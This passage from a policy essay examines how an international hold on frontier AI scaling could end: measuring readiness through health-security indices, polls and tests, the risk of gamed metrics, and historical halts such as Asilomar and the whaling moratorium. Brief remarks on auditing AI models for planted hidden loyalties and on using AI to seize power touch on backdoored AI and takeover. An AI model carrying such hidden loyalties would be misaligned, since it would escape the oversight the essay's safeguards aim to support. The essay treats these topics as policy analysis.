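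Democracies decide these questions without agreement by letting one side win for a few years and the other reverse the decision later. This suggests a narrower condition, that nobody should be able to use the next generation of AI to make their side's win permanent. The parties would need safeguards against an irreversible seizure of power, such as audits that reliably find planted loyalties, several independent developers near the ceiling, and military AI that no single person controls. Elections would decide the size of the dividend.

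The narrower condition works well for coups and well enough for unequal incomes. It works least well for gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no moment when anyone seizes power. For example, a government could weaken its courts and newspapers over ten years through a series of lawful votes. The parties could instead check whether people can still reverse course. This would mean checking whether elections still replace governments, and whether those governments can still tax AI companies or forbid a use of AI. But a decline in these abilities would be easier to dispute than a missing chip.

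A long hold also depends on an international agreement that includes China, which has no competitive national elections, so requiring them would rule out the agreement. The parties could more realistically require that no company or country gain a decisive lead over the others, and let each country add its own safeguards against a coup at home. That would protect countries from one another better than it would protect citizens from their own governments.

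## Can society's readiness be measured?

Most of the tests proposed so far for ending a hold require people to perform a task, such as finding hidden chips, refusing a disguised DNA order or keeping a hospital running during a cyberattack. Governments usually measure readiness by counting laws, budgets and staff, which is easier. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to check how well counting works, because detailed pandemic readiness scores for 195 countries had come out about ten weeks before China reported the outbreak.

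### Inputs, performance and outcomes

An input measure counts the money, laws, plans, staff and equipment a country has put in place. A performance measure records what people manage to do in a drill, a blind test or a red-team exercise, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. An outcome measure counts the harm in a real event.

The three measures gave different results for Britain's pandemic defences. In 2016 the government spent three days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic, and its *Exercise Cygnus Report* concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient to cope with one. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which mostly counts inputs, ranked Britain second in the world. The outcome in the Covid-19 pandemic was mixed. Britain had one of Europe's highest death rates in the first half of 2020, but it was also the first country to authorise a fully tested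 vaccine.

The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that officials accepted all 22 of the exercise's recommendations and acted on them. This is another input measure, and someone would have had to run the exercise again to learn whether the changes worked.

Each kind of measure has a weakness. Inputs are easy to count but may exist only on paper. A drill tests only the problems its designers thought of. Outcomes are the most convincing, but they depend on luck and the particular event. New Zealand ranked only 35th in the index but had very few deaths, partly because an island can close its borders.

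Outcomes also come too late for most readiness conditions, since defences against an AI-assisted pandemic need to be assessed before one happens. Smaller incidents can help. The Medicare breach showed that an urgent warning could sit in a public inbox, which counting Australian laws or staff would not have revealed. But for the worst harms, the parties to a hold would have to rely mainly on measures of performance.

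### The index that ranked America first

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019. Their researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, the United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain ranked second with 77.9, and the average score was slightly over 40.

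Some large gaps don't show in the total. GHS Index's *United States* profile gives the country 100 for planning its response to an emergency and zero for exercising those plans. The American health department ran a long pandemic drill, Crimson Contagion, that year, but the official account, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated three months after the index came out. A score based on public documents can't reflect a drill whose results are still private. HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reported that a draft assessment of the drill found the country unprepared and that the administration did little about many of the lessons.

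The first comparisons with COVID-19 deaths showed the opposite of what the index would suggest. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The score also did little to predict how soon a country would detect its first case, which depended mostly on air travel from China. A review of 20 studies by Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, included 12 on mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three found no clear link and three linked them to fewer deaths. One study is counted under both more and fewer deaths because its result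 reversed during the pandemic.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, describes a reversal in the major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score on the index and its death rate was 0.52. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. Judging the index six months into the pandemic would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from judging it a year later.

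Age and record-keeping both distorted the early comparisons. Haider and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over raised a country's death rate by about 10%. At that rate, a country where 20% of people are that old would have about four times the death rate of one where 5% are. Richer countries tend to have older populations and higher scores. They also record a larger share of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%.

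The main study to correct for both problems is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They began with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. For each country, they then calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{D}{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}$$

where $D$ is the country's excess deaths, $p_i$ is the number of its people in age group $i$, and $u_i$ is the American COVID-19 death rate in that age group. A ratio of 2 means that a country lost twice as many people as it would have lost at American rates.

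Before the age correction, the index was barely correlated with excess deaths (0.11). Afterwards, the correlation was −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to do better. After adjusting for national income, a score 20 points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.84 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. If preparedness caused this difference, the benefit would be large.

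### How far to trust the better result

The favourable result depends on which estimates of deaths are used, and all of them rely on models for countries with poor records. When the 2023 study's researchers replaced their main source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between the index and deaths disappeared. They point out that the models behind these alternatives rely more on reported deaths, which may make them worse for this purpose. But GHS Index notes that some of the researchers came from NTI, which helped create the index, so an independent replication would be useful.

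The choice of adjustments also matters. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used estimates from the same institute for 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted for more factors, including smoking, body weight and air pollution, and analysed infection rates separately from death rates among the infected. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either rate.

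A newer study by Jang, Choi and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement (*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2026). Across 59 countries, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. A real link is harder to detect in smaller groups, but the overall link seems to largely reflect differences between rich and poorer countries.

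This weakens the case for using a similar score to decide when a hold ends. Only a few countries are central to frontier AI, and most of them are rich or have capable governments. The parties would need a score that shows whether the United States is readier this year than last, or readier than Britain, and the index was weakest at such comparisons. Even in the favourable 2023 study, the United States did worse than 40 of the 57 high-income countries.

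NTI had already warned in 2020, in *The U.S. and COVID-19*, that the United States' first place in the index did not mean the country was adequately prepared. The index ranked it 175th for access to healthcare.

Governments' general competence predicted deaths better than their specific preparations did. In the 2023 study, the overall score accounted for about 15% of the variation in deaths between countries (a correlation of −0.39, squared). One component, government effectiveness, accounted for about 36%. Whether a country had exercised its response plans accounted for less than 2%, although public documents contain little about how well a drill went. An AI readiness score might similarly predict outcomes best when it measured how well a government works in general, which nobody can improve much in a year or two.

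### Scores for AI governance

Several organisations already score countries' readiness for AI, but not all define it the same way. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index mostly measures whether an economy can make good use of AI. It ranked Singapore first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Denmark with 0.78 and the United States with 0.77. A country could raise its score by improving its internet connections and still have no way to stop a dangerous model.

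*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, contains the closest thing to a readiness score for governing frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. A researcher there and one at Cambridge led the project, and contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which are among the companies such governance is meant to restrain.

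The assessment covers 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and India. Researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts about each country as of 31 August 2026, and recorded yes or no for each. On incident reporting, for example, they asked whether there is an official channel, whether the law requires reports, whether it covers near misses, and whether officials have handled any actual incidents. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier for each indicator, from S (the best) to D.

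The facts have no numerical weights. A country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, which depend on certain key arrangements and on evidence that officials have used them. The report charts each country's tiers but does not combine them into a total or a ranking. This is sensible because an average lets strength in one area hide a complete absence in another, as it did with America's zero for drills.

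The next table gives the share of all assessments in each area that reached the top two tiers, S and A, which the report treats as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Area | Share in top two tiers | Most common strength | Least common strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 51% | Setting standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and ability to carry out policy (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Watching for new risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
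| Cooperation and training | 41% | Joining international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification | 36% | Publishing safety information (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety | 34% | Safety research (11) | Limits on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

High-income countries did best overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries, which include China and Brazil, did about as well as the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), and both groups did much worse than the high-income countries.

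The pattern in the table is believable, because it is easier to write a standard or join a committee than to restrict a company's product. But the tiers share several of the health index's problems. They depend on public evidence, so a "no" may mean only that the researchers couldn't find a document. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU laws, whether or not each country has enough staff to apply them. The assessment also covers whether officials have held exercises or taken enforcement action, which makes it better than a count of laws, but a "yes" for an exercise doesn't show how well the participants performed.

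The assessment also leaves out military AI and covers only governance, so a country could reach the top tier on every indicator with no stockpiled respirators and with unpatched hospital computers. For a hold, it would work best as a list of gaps to fill before running drills.

### Asking the public

Public buy-in is harder to define than a stockpile. Polls on AI in 2026 mostly measure mood, such as whether people are worried about AI or think it is developing too fast. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still accept a small, well-tested rise in the ceiling, and someone who likes AI may oppose it. To get useful answers, pollsters would need to name the step, explain what tests the defences had passed, and ask whether to go ahead.

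Small changes in wording can change a poll's result. In 1940 the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether their country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54% of those with an opinion said yes. He asked others whether it should allow such speeches, and 75% said no. Both answers would in practice ban the speeches, but only the second would pass a 60% threshold. The parties would therefore have to agree on the exact wording years in advance, before either side knew which version would help it.

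They would also have to set the number of polls in advance. Suppose that 48% of people support raising the ceiling and the threshold is 50%. A single poll of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of wrongly showing a majority. If a government could poll every month and stop once a poll showed a majority, it would have about a 66% chance of seeing one within ten months, even if public opinion stayed the same.

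Another method is a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen at random hear evidence for several weekends before voting. This gives a better idea of what the public would think if it had time to study the question. But with 100 members, the result could easily differ by ten points from that of the whole country, and each side would fight over which experts got to speak.

In autocracies, the difficulty is whether people feel safe enough to answer honestly. Researchers can partly get around this with a list experiment. They give one group three harmless statements and a second group the same three plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. If the averages are $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$, the share who agree with the sensitive statement is

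$$\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1$$

and nobody has had to reveal their own answer. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tried this in China. Over 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the lists put support between 50% and 70%. The method could give a rough idea of Chinese opinion on AI, but only if Beijing allowed independent researchers to use it and publish what they found.

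If consent were counted worldwide, a majority could approve a step that nearly every American opposed, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population. A separate threshold for each country would avoid that, but the condition would then mean different things in different places. In a democracy, the best available measure is probably a legislative vote or a referendum on a specific rise in the ceiling. In China, the parties could record only the government's consent. Both sides would have to agree before raising a joint ceiling, so American voters could hold China back. Chinese citizens would have no such power over the United States, and Beijing might well refuse those terms.

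Trust is worth measuring as well as consent because people who distrust officials may ignore a warning, however quickly it arrives. Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer COVID-19 infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented about 13%. The United States scored zero for public confidence in government in the 2019 index because fewer than a quarter of people had any.

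### When a lot depends on the number

Little depended on the readiness scores above, but an exit condition would determine when companies could build products worth billions. People would therefore have strong reasons to influence the result. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target.

Companies can pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A DNA supplier that learned to spot inspectors' orders could likewise refuse only those and fill the rest.

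Governments can also put pressure on the organization that scores them. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business there, and many governments changed their laws to move up. In 2021 the Bank abandoned the ranking after investigators found that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had altered data to improve China's position in the 2018 edition from 85th to 78th.

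Opponents of scaling could also game a test by failing it on purpose. A government that wanted the hold to continue could understaff its evaluators or let its own laboratories miss a practice outbreak. A single official who thought stronger AI would be a disaster might do this without orders and feel it was right. In either case, it would be hard to tell whether the failure was deliberate or due to incompetence.

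The most obvious remedy is to keep the details of each test secret, as with the disguised DNA orders, but the secrecy should end when the test does. Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports that Britain's COVID-19 inquiry heard that the lessons of Exercise Cygnus were kept secret from local government, whose staff had to run much of the response. According to the National Academies, American health agencies have no standard method for reviewing an exercise, and worries about legal liability and politics discourage frank reports. Someone other than the people being tested should therefore write the report.

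Another option is to change the measures regularly so that nobody can prepare for a particular one, but then results from different years are no longer comparable. The health index had 34 indicators in 2019 and 37 in 2021, and the top score, that of the United States, fell from 83.5 to 75.9. Those two scores alone are not enough to tell whether American preparedness got worse or the questions got harder. Changing details, such as which virus a vaccine drill uses, works better than changing the pass mark.

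The parties could also require a country to pass several measures. A supplier might cheat on one kind of test order, but cheating would be much harder if the parties also audited its records and interviewed former staff. However, well-prepared countries would fail more often. Some of the tests proposed earlier require 29 successes out of 29 as evidence of a 90% success rate. A country that succeeds 99% of the time would still fail such a test about one time in four. If two countries each had to pass four of these tests, and the true success rate was 99% in all eight, the chance of passing them all at the first attempt would be only 10%. A saboteur could also spoil the whole set by causing a single failure.

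Larger tests that allow a few failures are much better. Succeeding in at least 59 of 61 trials provides the same evidence as succeeding in 29 of 29, but the country with a 99% success rate would pass 98% of the time, and its chance of passing all eight tests would rise to about 83%. A saboteur would usually have to cause two or three failures, which is harder to hide than causing one. The parties would have to pay for about twice as many trials, but that seems well worth it because an unlucky result could delay scaling for everyone.

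### What the parties could test

The next table sorts the readiness conditions by what the parties could test at the current level of AI. Grading them for use in a treaty is a further step.

| Condition | Testable now | Testable in part | Not testable in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement | Whether inspectors can find hidden chips | Whether inspectors can tell training from ordinary use | Whether a government will keep its word when it could win by cheating |
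| Government oversight | How fast a warning reaches someone who can act; whether an order to stop a model works | Whether evaluators can judge models with new abilities | Whether the next government will keep the rules |
| Pandemic defences | Stockpiles, DNA screening and detection of a practice outbreak | How fast developers could make a vaccine | How well the defences would handle a very unusual pathogen |
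| Cyber defences | How fast users install fixes; whether hospitals and grids withstand current AI | Whether they would withstand slightly stronger AI | Whether they would withstand far stronger AI |
| Spread of power | Who owns the computing power and who holds the votes | Whether auditors can find a model's hidden loyalties | Whether a leader would obey a court that ruled against them |
| Public consent | Votes on a specific step in democracies | What people would think after studying the question | Free consent where people fear to speak |

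Readiness is easiest to test in physical defences and hardest to test where it depends on what powerful people will choose to do later, when the stakes are higher than in any drill. Past behaviour is some guide, because a government that has already obeyed an unwelcome court ruling, or let inspectors report an embarrassing breach, has given better evidence than one that has only passed a law saying it would.

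## How did earlier conditional halts end?

People have halted promising or profitable work before and set a condition for resuming it. Biologists who stopped certain experiments in 1974 and 2014 could resume most of them within four years. The halts on commercial whaling and on new nuclear power plants in California are still in force after 40 and 50 years. The size of the danger doesn't explain the difference, since an engineered virus could do far more harm than whaling.

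### Recombinant DNA: a pause of months

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 researchers could put such DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the new DNA as it multiplies. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so scientists worried that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread.

In July 1974, eleven scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. They asked for the pause to last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the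 molecules from spreading. They acknowledged that they were acting on a potential risk that nobody had demonstrated.

Nobody had formal authority to declare either condition met. The letter called for an international meeting, and in practice the scientists who attended made the decision. Until then, every laboratory kept to the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

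The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The scientists came by invitation, and many were doing or planning the experiments in question. On the last day they voted by show of hands, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safe conditions.

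They had not met the first condition. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. They relied instead on the second condition, matching the strength of the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from lab coats to airlocks and showers. Biological containment used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

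The pause had lasted seven months for most of the work. NIH, the government agency that paid for most of the research, issued detailed American guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after the letter (NIH, 1976). These guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

NIH then loosened the rules in steps. Under a procedure added in 1978, the agency made proposed changes public at least 30 days before an advisory committee discussed them in an open meeting, and the NIH director made the final decision (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In January 1980 the agency relaxed the containment rules for many experiments with a weakened strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Two scientists, one of whom had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee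 voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

This is the best historical example of something like a staged ceiling. Researchers learned that the dangers were small by doing the experiments under containment, and NIH relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. But they were also lucky, because the people who judged the risk wanted to do the research, and the outcome might have been much worse if the organisms had been as dangerous as some feared.

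### Gain-of-function research: a pause that came back

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities. On 17 October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for such research that was likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals through the air. It asked researchers with existing or private funding to pause voluntarily.

The government would end the pause once it had adopted a new policy on such research. It didn't have to show that the experiments were safe or persuade their critics. U.S. Government (2014) planned six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy.

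Even so, the pause lasted 38 months. Officials had general guidance in January 2017, and the health department then took 11 months to turn it into a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. The department issued the framework on 19 December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day. Some experts thought the framework left important questions open, including how scientists should publish their results, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

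The argument continued, particularly after COVID-19. The government released a broader policy in 2024, but on 5 May 2025, the month it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for a second suspension of "dangerous" gain-of-function research, to last "at least until" the new policy was complete. Officials had 120 days, until early September 2025, to write it.

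They finished on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The new policy bars federal funding for research with any of seven kinds of dangerous result, such as making a pathogen more contagious or recreating an extinct pathogen, if it could seriously harm society. An independent body must first review research that might have such a result. But the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until agencies have published their own guidance, which they must do by mid-January 2027, and until the review system exists.

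*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over new US rules for high-risk pathogen research, reported in September that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules for such research, said the wording was so uncertain that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict.

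So a government can end a halt without anyone else's consent if it sets the condition, writes the document that meets it and judges the result. It can also extend the halt or start another. The words "at least" in the 2025 order left room for officials to add conditions, and they faced no evident consequence for missing the deadline. Only researchers with federal money had to wait. The order also required a strategy for privately funded work within 180 days. The July 2026 policy leaves that strategy to a working group and notes that stopping all such research would take a new law.

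### Commercial whaling: the science was ready first

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero. The limits took effect with the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts, according to the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (2005). Some indigenous communities could still hunt under separate limits.

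The original condition was technical. By 1990 at the latest, the commission was to assess how the ban had affected whale stocks and consider setting other limits. Its scientists then developed the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a catch limit from past catches and estimates of whale numbers. The less certain the estimate, the lower the limit. If a stock is below 54% of its estimated size before whaling, the limit is zero. The scientists tested the procedure on simulated whale populations, including some with deliberately wrong data.

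The commission accepted the method in 1994 but didn't put it to use. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), members first had to write every part of a wider Revised Management Scheme into the treaty's binding rules. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* lists the main missing parts as an effective system of inspectors and observers and a way to keep total catches within the limits. This was a reasonable readiness condition, because even a good formula for catch limits is little use if whalers lie about their catches. In the early 1990s, Russian scientists had revealed that Soviet fleets had killed roughly 180,000 whales without reporting them.

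Only the commission could declare this condition met, and changing the binding rules takes a three-quarters majority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The ban passed in 1982 with 78% of the vote, excluding abstentions, slightly more than it needed. Lifting the ban requires the same majority, so just over a quarter of the countries voting can block it.

The talks on inspection failed. After more than ten years, the members were divided. At the 2005 meeting in South Korea, a proposal from Denmark and South Korea on how to continue got 2 votes for and 26 against, with 27 abstentions, according to the meeting notes, *International Whaling Commission*. The commission's *Chronological Overview* records that it had acknowledged an impasse by 2007.

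Members disagreed partly over practical matters, such as the cost of the checks and how strict they should be. But some didn't want whaling to resume under any inspection scheme. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states the government's opposition to all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous communities. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, has published an account of wider objections, including that killing whales for profit is inhumane, that whales belong to humanity as a whole, and that nobody can regulate whaling effectively. Better inspections address only the last of these. A government that held the other two views had good reason to vote against even an excellent inspection scheme, because agreeing to one would make whaling more likely to resume.

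Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the ban. A country that formally objects to one of the commission's rules isn't bound by it. *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013), a campaigners' summary, notes that Norway resumed commercial whaling on that basis in 1993. Japan had been killing whales in the Antarctic since the 1987/88 season under permits for scientific research. In 2018 it proposed a way to resume commercial hunting, lost by 27 votes to 41, and left the commission the next year to hunt in its own waters. After 40 years, the ban is still in force for the countries that accept it.

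The whaling ban is the closest of the five cases to an AI hold with readiness conditions. Suppose the parties to an AI hold agree that researchers have solved alignment, but must still settle how inspectors will monitor further scaling. By then, some governments and many voters may have decided that they never want AI to become more capable. They could prolong the hold by finding fault with each inspection plan, without arguing that AI is unsafe. Supporters of whaling would call this tactic obstruction. Opponents would reply that the ban did what they wanted and that many whale populations have grown since, so whether the whaling talks count as a failure depends on what one thinks the ban was for.

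### California's wait for somewhere to put nuclear waste

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants. The law exempted plants that were already under way, including Diablo Canyon, the only one still running in the state. One of the law's conditions concerns high-level waste, mostly used reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

*Cal. Public Resources Code § 25524.2* is unusually specific about how to meet this condition. A federal agency must have approved a demonstrated means of permanent disposal, though no disposal site has to be open. The state's Energy Commission must then find that this has happened and report to the legislature. Either house has 100 legislative days to reject the finding by majority vote. If one does, the commission reconsiders, and if it reaches the same conclusion, both houses would have to pass a law to stop the finding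 from taking effect.

The Energy Commission has never made the finding. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) reports that the federal nuclear regulator has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists. The federal government was supposed to start taking waste by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national disposal site, but legal, technical and management problems stalled the project. In June 2026, two California members of Congress were still complaining that their colleagues avoided the subject, according to E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026).

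The main obstacle is political rather than technical. Finland has built a deep repository for its own used fuel, but the California law requires approval by the federal government, which would have to overcome the objections of whichever state got the waste. So a condition that looks like a technical finding by a state agency depends on an agreement that the agency has no power to bring about.

Opponents of the law have also tried to remove it. The utility PG&E challenged it all the way to the US Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1983 because states may regulate the economics of nuclear power, though not its safety. The Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), which supports the law, counts half a dozen failed bills in the last 20 years that tried to get around it. The latest bill began as an attempt to end the ban, but lawmakers changed it to require a study, according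 to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The governor signed the new version on 30 September 2026. It gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess whether the state could use new nuclear plants and to recommend changes to the law behind the ban, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026).

After 50 years, the halt therefore seems more likely to end because legislators change their minds than because anyone meets the condition. For much of that time there was little pressure to end it, since American utilities ordered almost no new reactors anywhere between the late 1970s and the 2000s.

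### Editing human embryos: consensus without a test

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that the resulting person could pass on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of a summit held by the American, British and Chinese science academies said that using it to create a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

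The organisers judged that nobody had yet met these criteria for any proposed use and wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis", as Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* reports. They didn't specify how to recognise a consensus, how many countries it had to include or who would announce it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* points out that the summit wasn't designed to produce a consensus even among its participants.

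In November 2018, less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the organisers of a third summit still called the practice unacceptable in 2023. The halt has mostly held, but largely because of national laws and the state of the science. The consensus condition didn't stop the one scientist determined to go ahead, and it provided no orderly way to end the halt.

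### Documents and agreements

| Halt | What had to happen | Whose consent that took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or ways to prevent spread | Scientists, then the NIH director | Most work resumed after 7 months; American guidelines after 23 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new government policy | The American government | Ended after 38 months |
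| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | A new policy, then agency guidance and a review system | The American government | Still in force in September 2026, after 16 months |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | A review of stocks, then an inspection scheme | Three quarters of voting countries, including some opposed to all whaling | In force after 40 years |
| Nuclear plants in California, 1976 | A federally approved way to dispose of waste | State and federal agencies and, in practice, the place that would take the waste | In force after 50 years |
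| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Safety and broad societal consensus | Nobody in particular | Broken by one scientist within 3 years |

The halts that ended did so when a known body could write a document. These documents were the Asilomar statement in 1975 and the health department's framework in 2017. Whaling remains banned because lifting the ban would require opposing sides to agree. California's halt could also end with a document, a finding by its Energy Commission, but the commission doesn't control the facts it must report. So whoever can declare a condition met must also be able to bring it about, or at least not depend on people who want it to fail.

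An easy condition may result from agreement rather than cause it. Most scientists at Asilomar already wanted the experiments to resume, so they had good reason to accept a condition they could meet. Countries that wanted to end whaling for good had no such reason. If the parties to an AI hold were as divided as the whaling commission, a simpler exit condition might not help, because those who wanted the hold to last wouldn't agree to it.

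A document can also end a halt without making anyone much safer. Officials met the condition for ending the halt the day they issued the 2017 framework, but within eight years the government had rewritten the rules and suspended some of the research again. An AI hold that ended once each country had adopted a pandemic plan would have the same weakness, since a plan can be inadequate, as Britain's was before COVID-19. A test result, such as how many suppliers refuse a disguised DNA order, would be better evidence of readiness and just as definite.

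Even the government's own documents were late. The 2014 process and the policy that Trump ordered in 2025 both took more than three times as long as the maximum planned. If regulators preparing for stronger AI slipped by the same factor, a condition meant to take two years to meet would take more than six.

For AI, stockpiles of respirators and tests of DNA suppliers look most like the conditions that people met, because inspectors could certify them and each government could do most of the work within its own borders. An agreement between the United States and China on how to raise a ceiling looks more like the whaling scheme. A requirement that power be spread fairly, without defining "fairly", would repeat the mistake of the genome-editing summit.

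The cases also differ in how many people could break the halt. In 1974 few laboratories could make recombinant DNA, and one agency paid for most of the American work. Whaling fleets are hard to hide completely, though the Soviet Union hid a great many of its catches. He Jiankui needed only a small team and some willing couples. Training a frontier model currently takes thousands of chips, so an AI hold would start closer to whaling. It would move towards the genome-editing case as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a violator needed.

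### How far the comparison goes

Four main cases are too few to establish a rule. Two of the halts have ended and two haven't. If someone picked at random a feature that exactly two of the four shared, there would be a one-in-six chance that it matched the two that ended. Anyone who tried several features would probably find one that seemed to explain why some halts ended and others didn't.

The cases are also limited to well-known halts with a stated condition, which leaves out pauses that people dropped quietly and nearly all arms-control and environmental treaties. Other cases might have supported the pattern more strongly. For example, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in March 2019 after two crashes, and the American regulator let it fly again 20 months later, after approving Boeing's fixes. But that halt depended on a technical condition and a single regulator in each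 country, so it provides little evidence about readiness.

The biggest difference between these halts and a halt on AI scaling is the pressure to resume. The Asilomar statement noted that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, so hardly anyone was losing money during the pause. Whaling was a small industry by the 1980s, and a country that gave it up lost no military advantage. But AI companies have already committed to buying enormous amounts of computing power, and the American and Chinese governments regard AI as central to their security.

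This pressure could push AI negotiators to finish an inspection scheme of the kind the whaling commission was able to leave unfinished. It would also make a decades-long stalemate much less likely. Japan stayed in the whaling commission for more than 30 years after the ban began, and when it left, its decision to hunt in its own waters didn't force any other country to start whaling. If a major power left an AI agreement and began training stronger models, its rivals would feel they had to do the same within months.

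## Would readiness conditions delay AI indefinitely?

Rivalry between companies and countries would make it hard to hold AI back for as long as the whaling ban has lasted. Yet some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose a pause because they think it might never end. Readiness conditions could add to that risk, since the parties would have more things to wait for.

### The argument that a pause could become permanent

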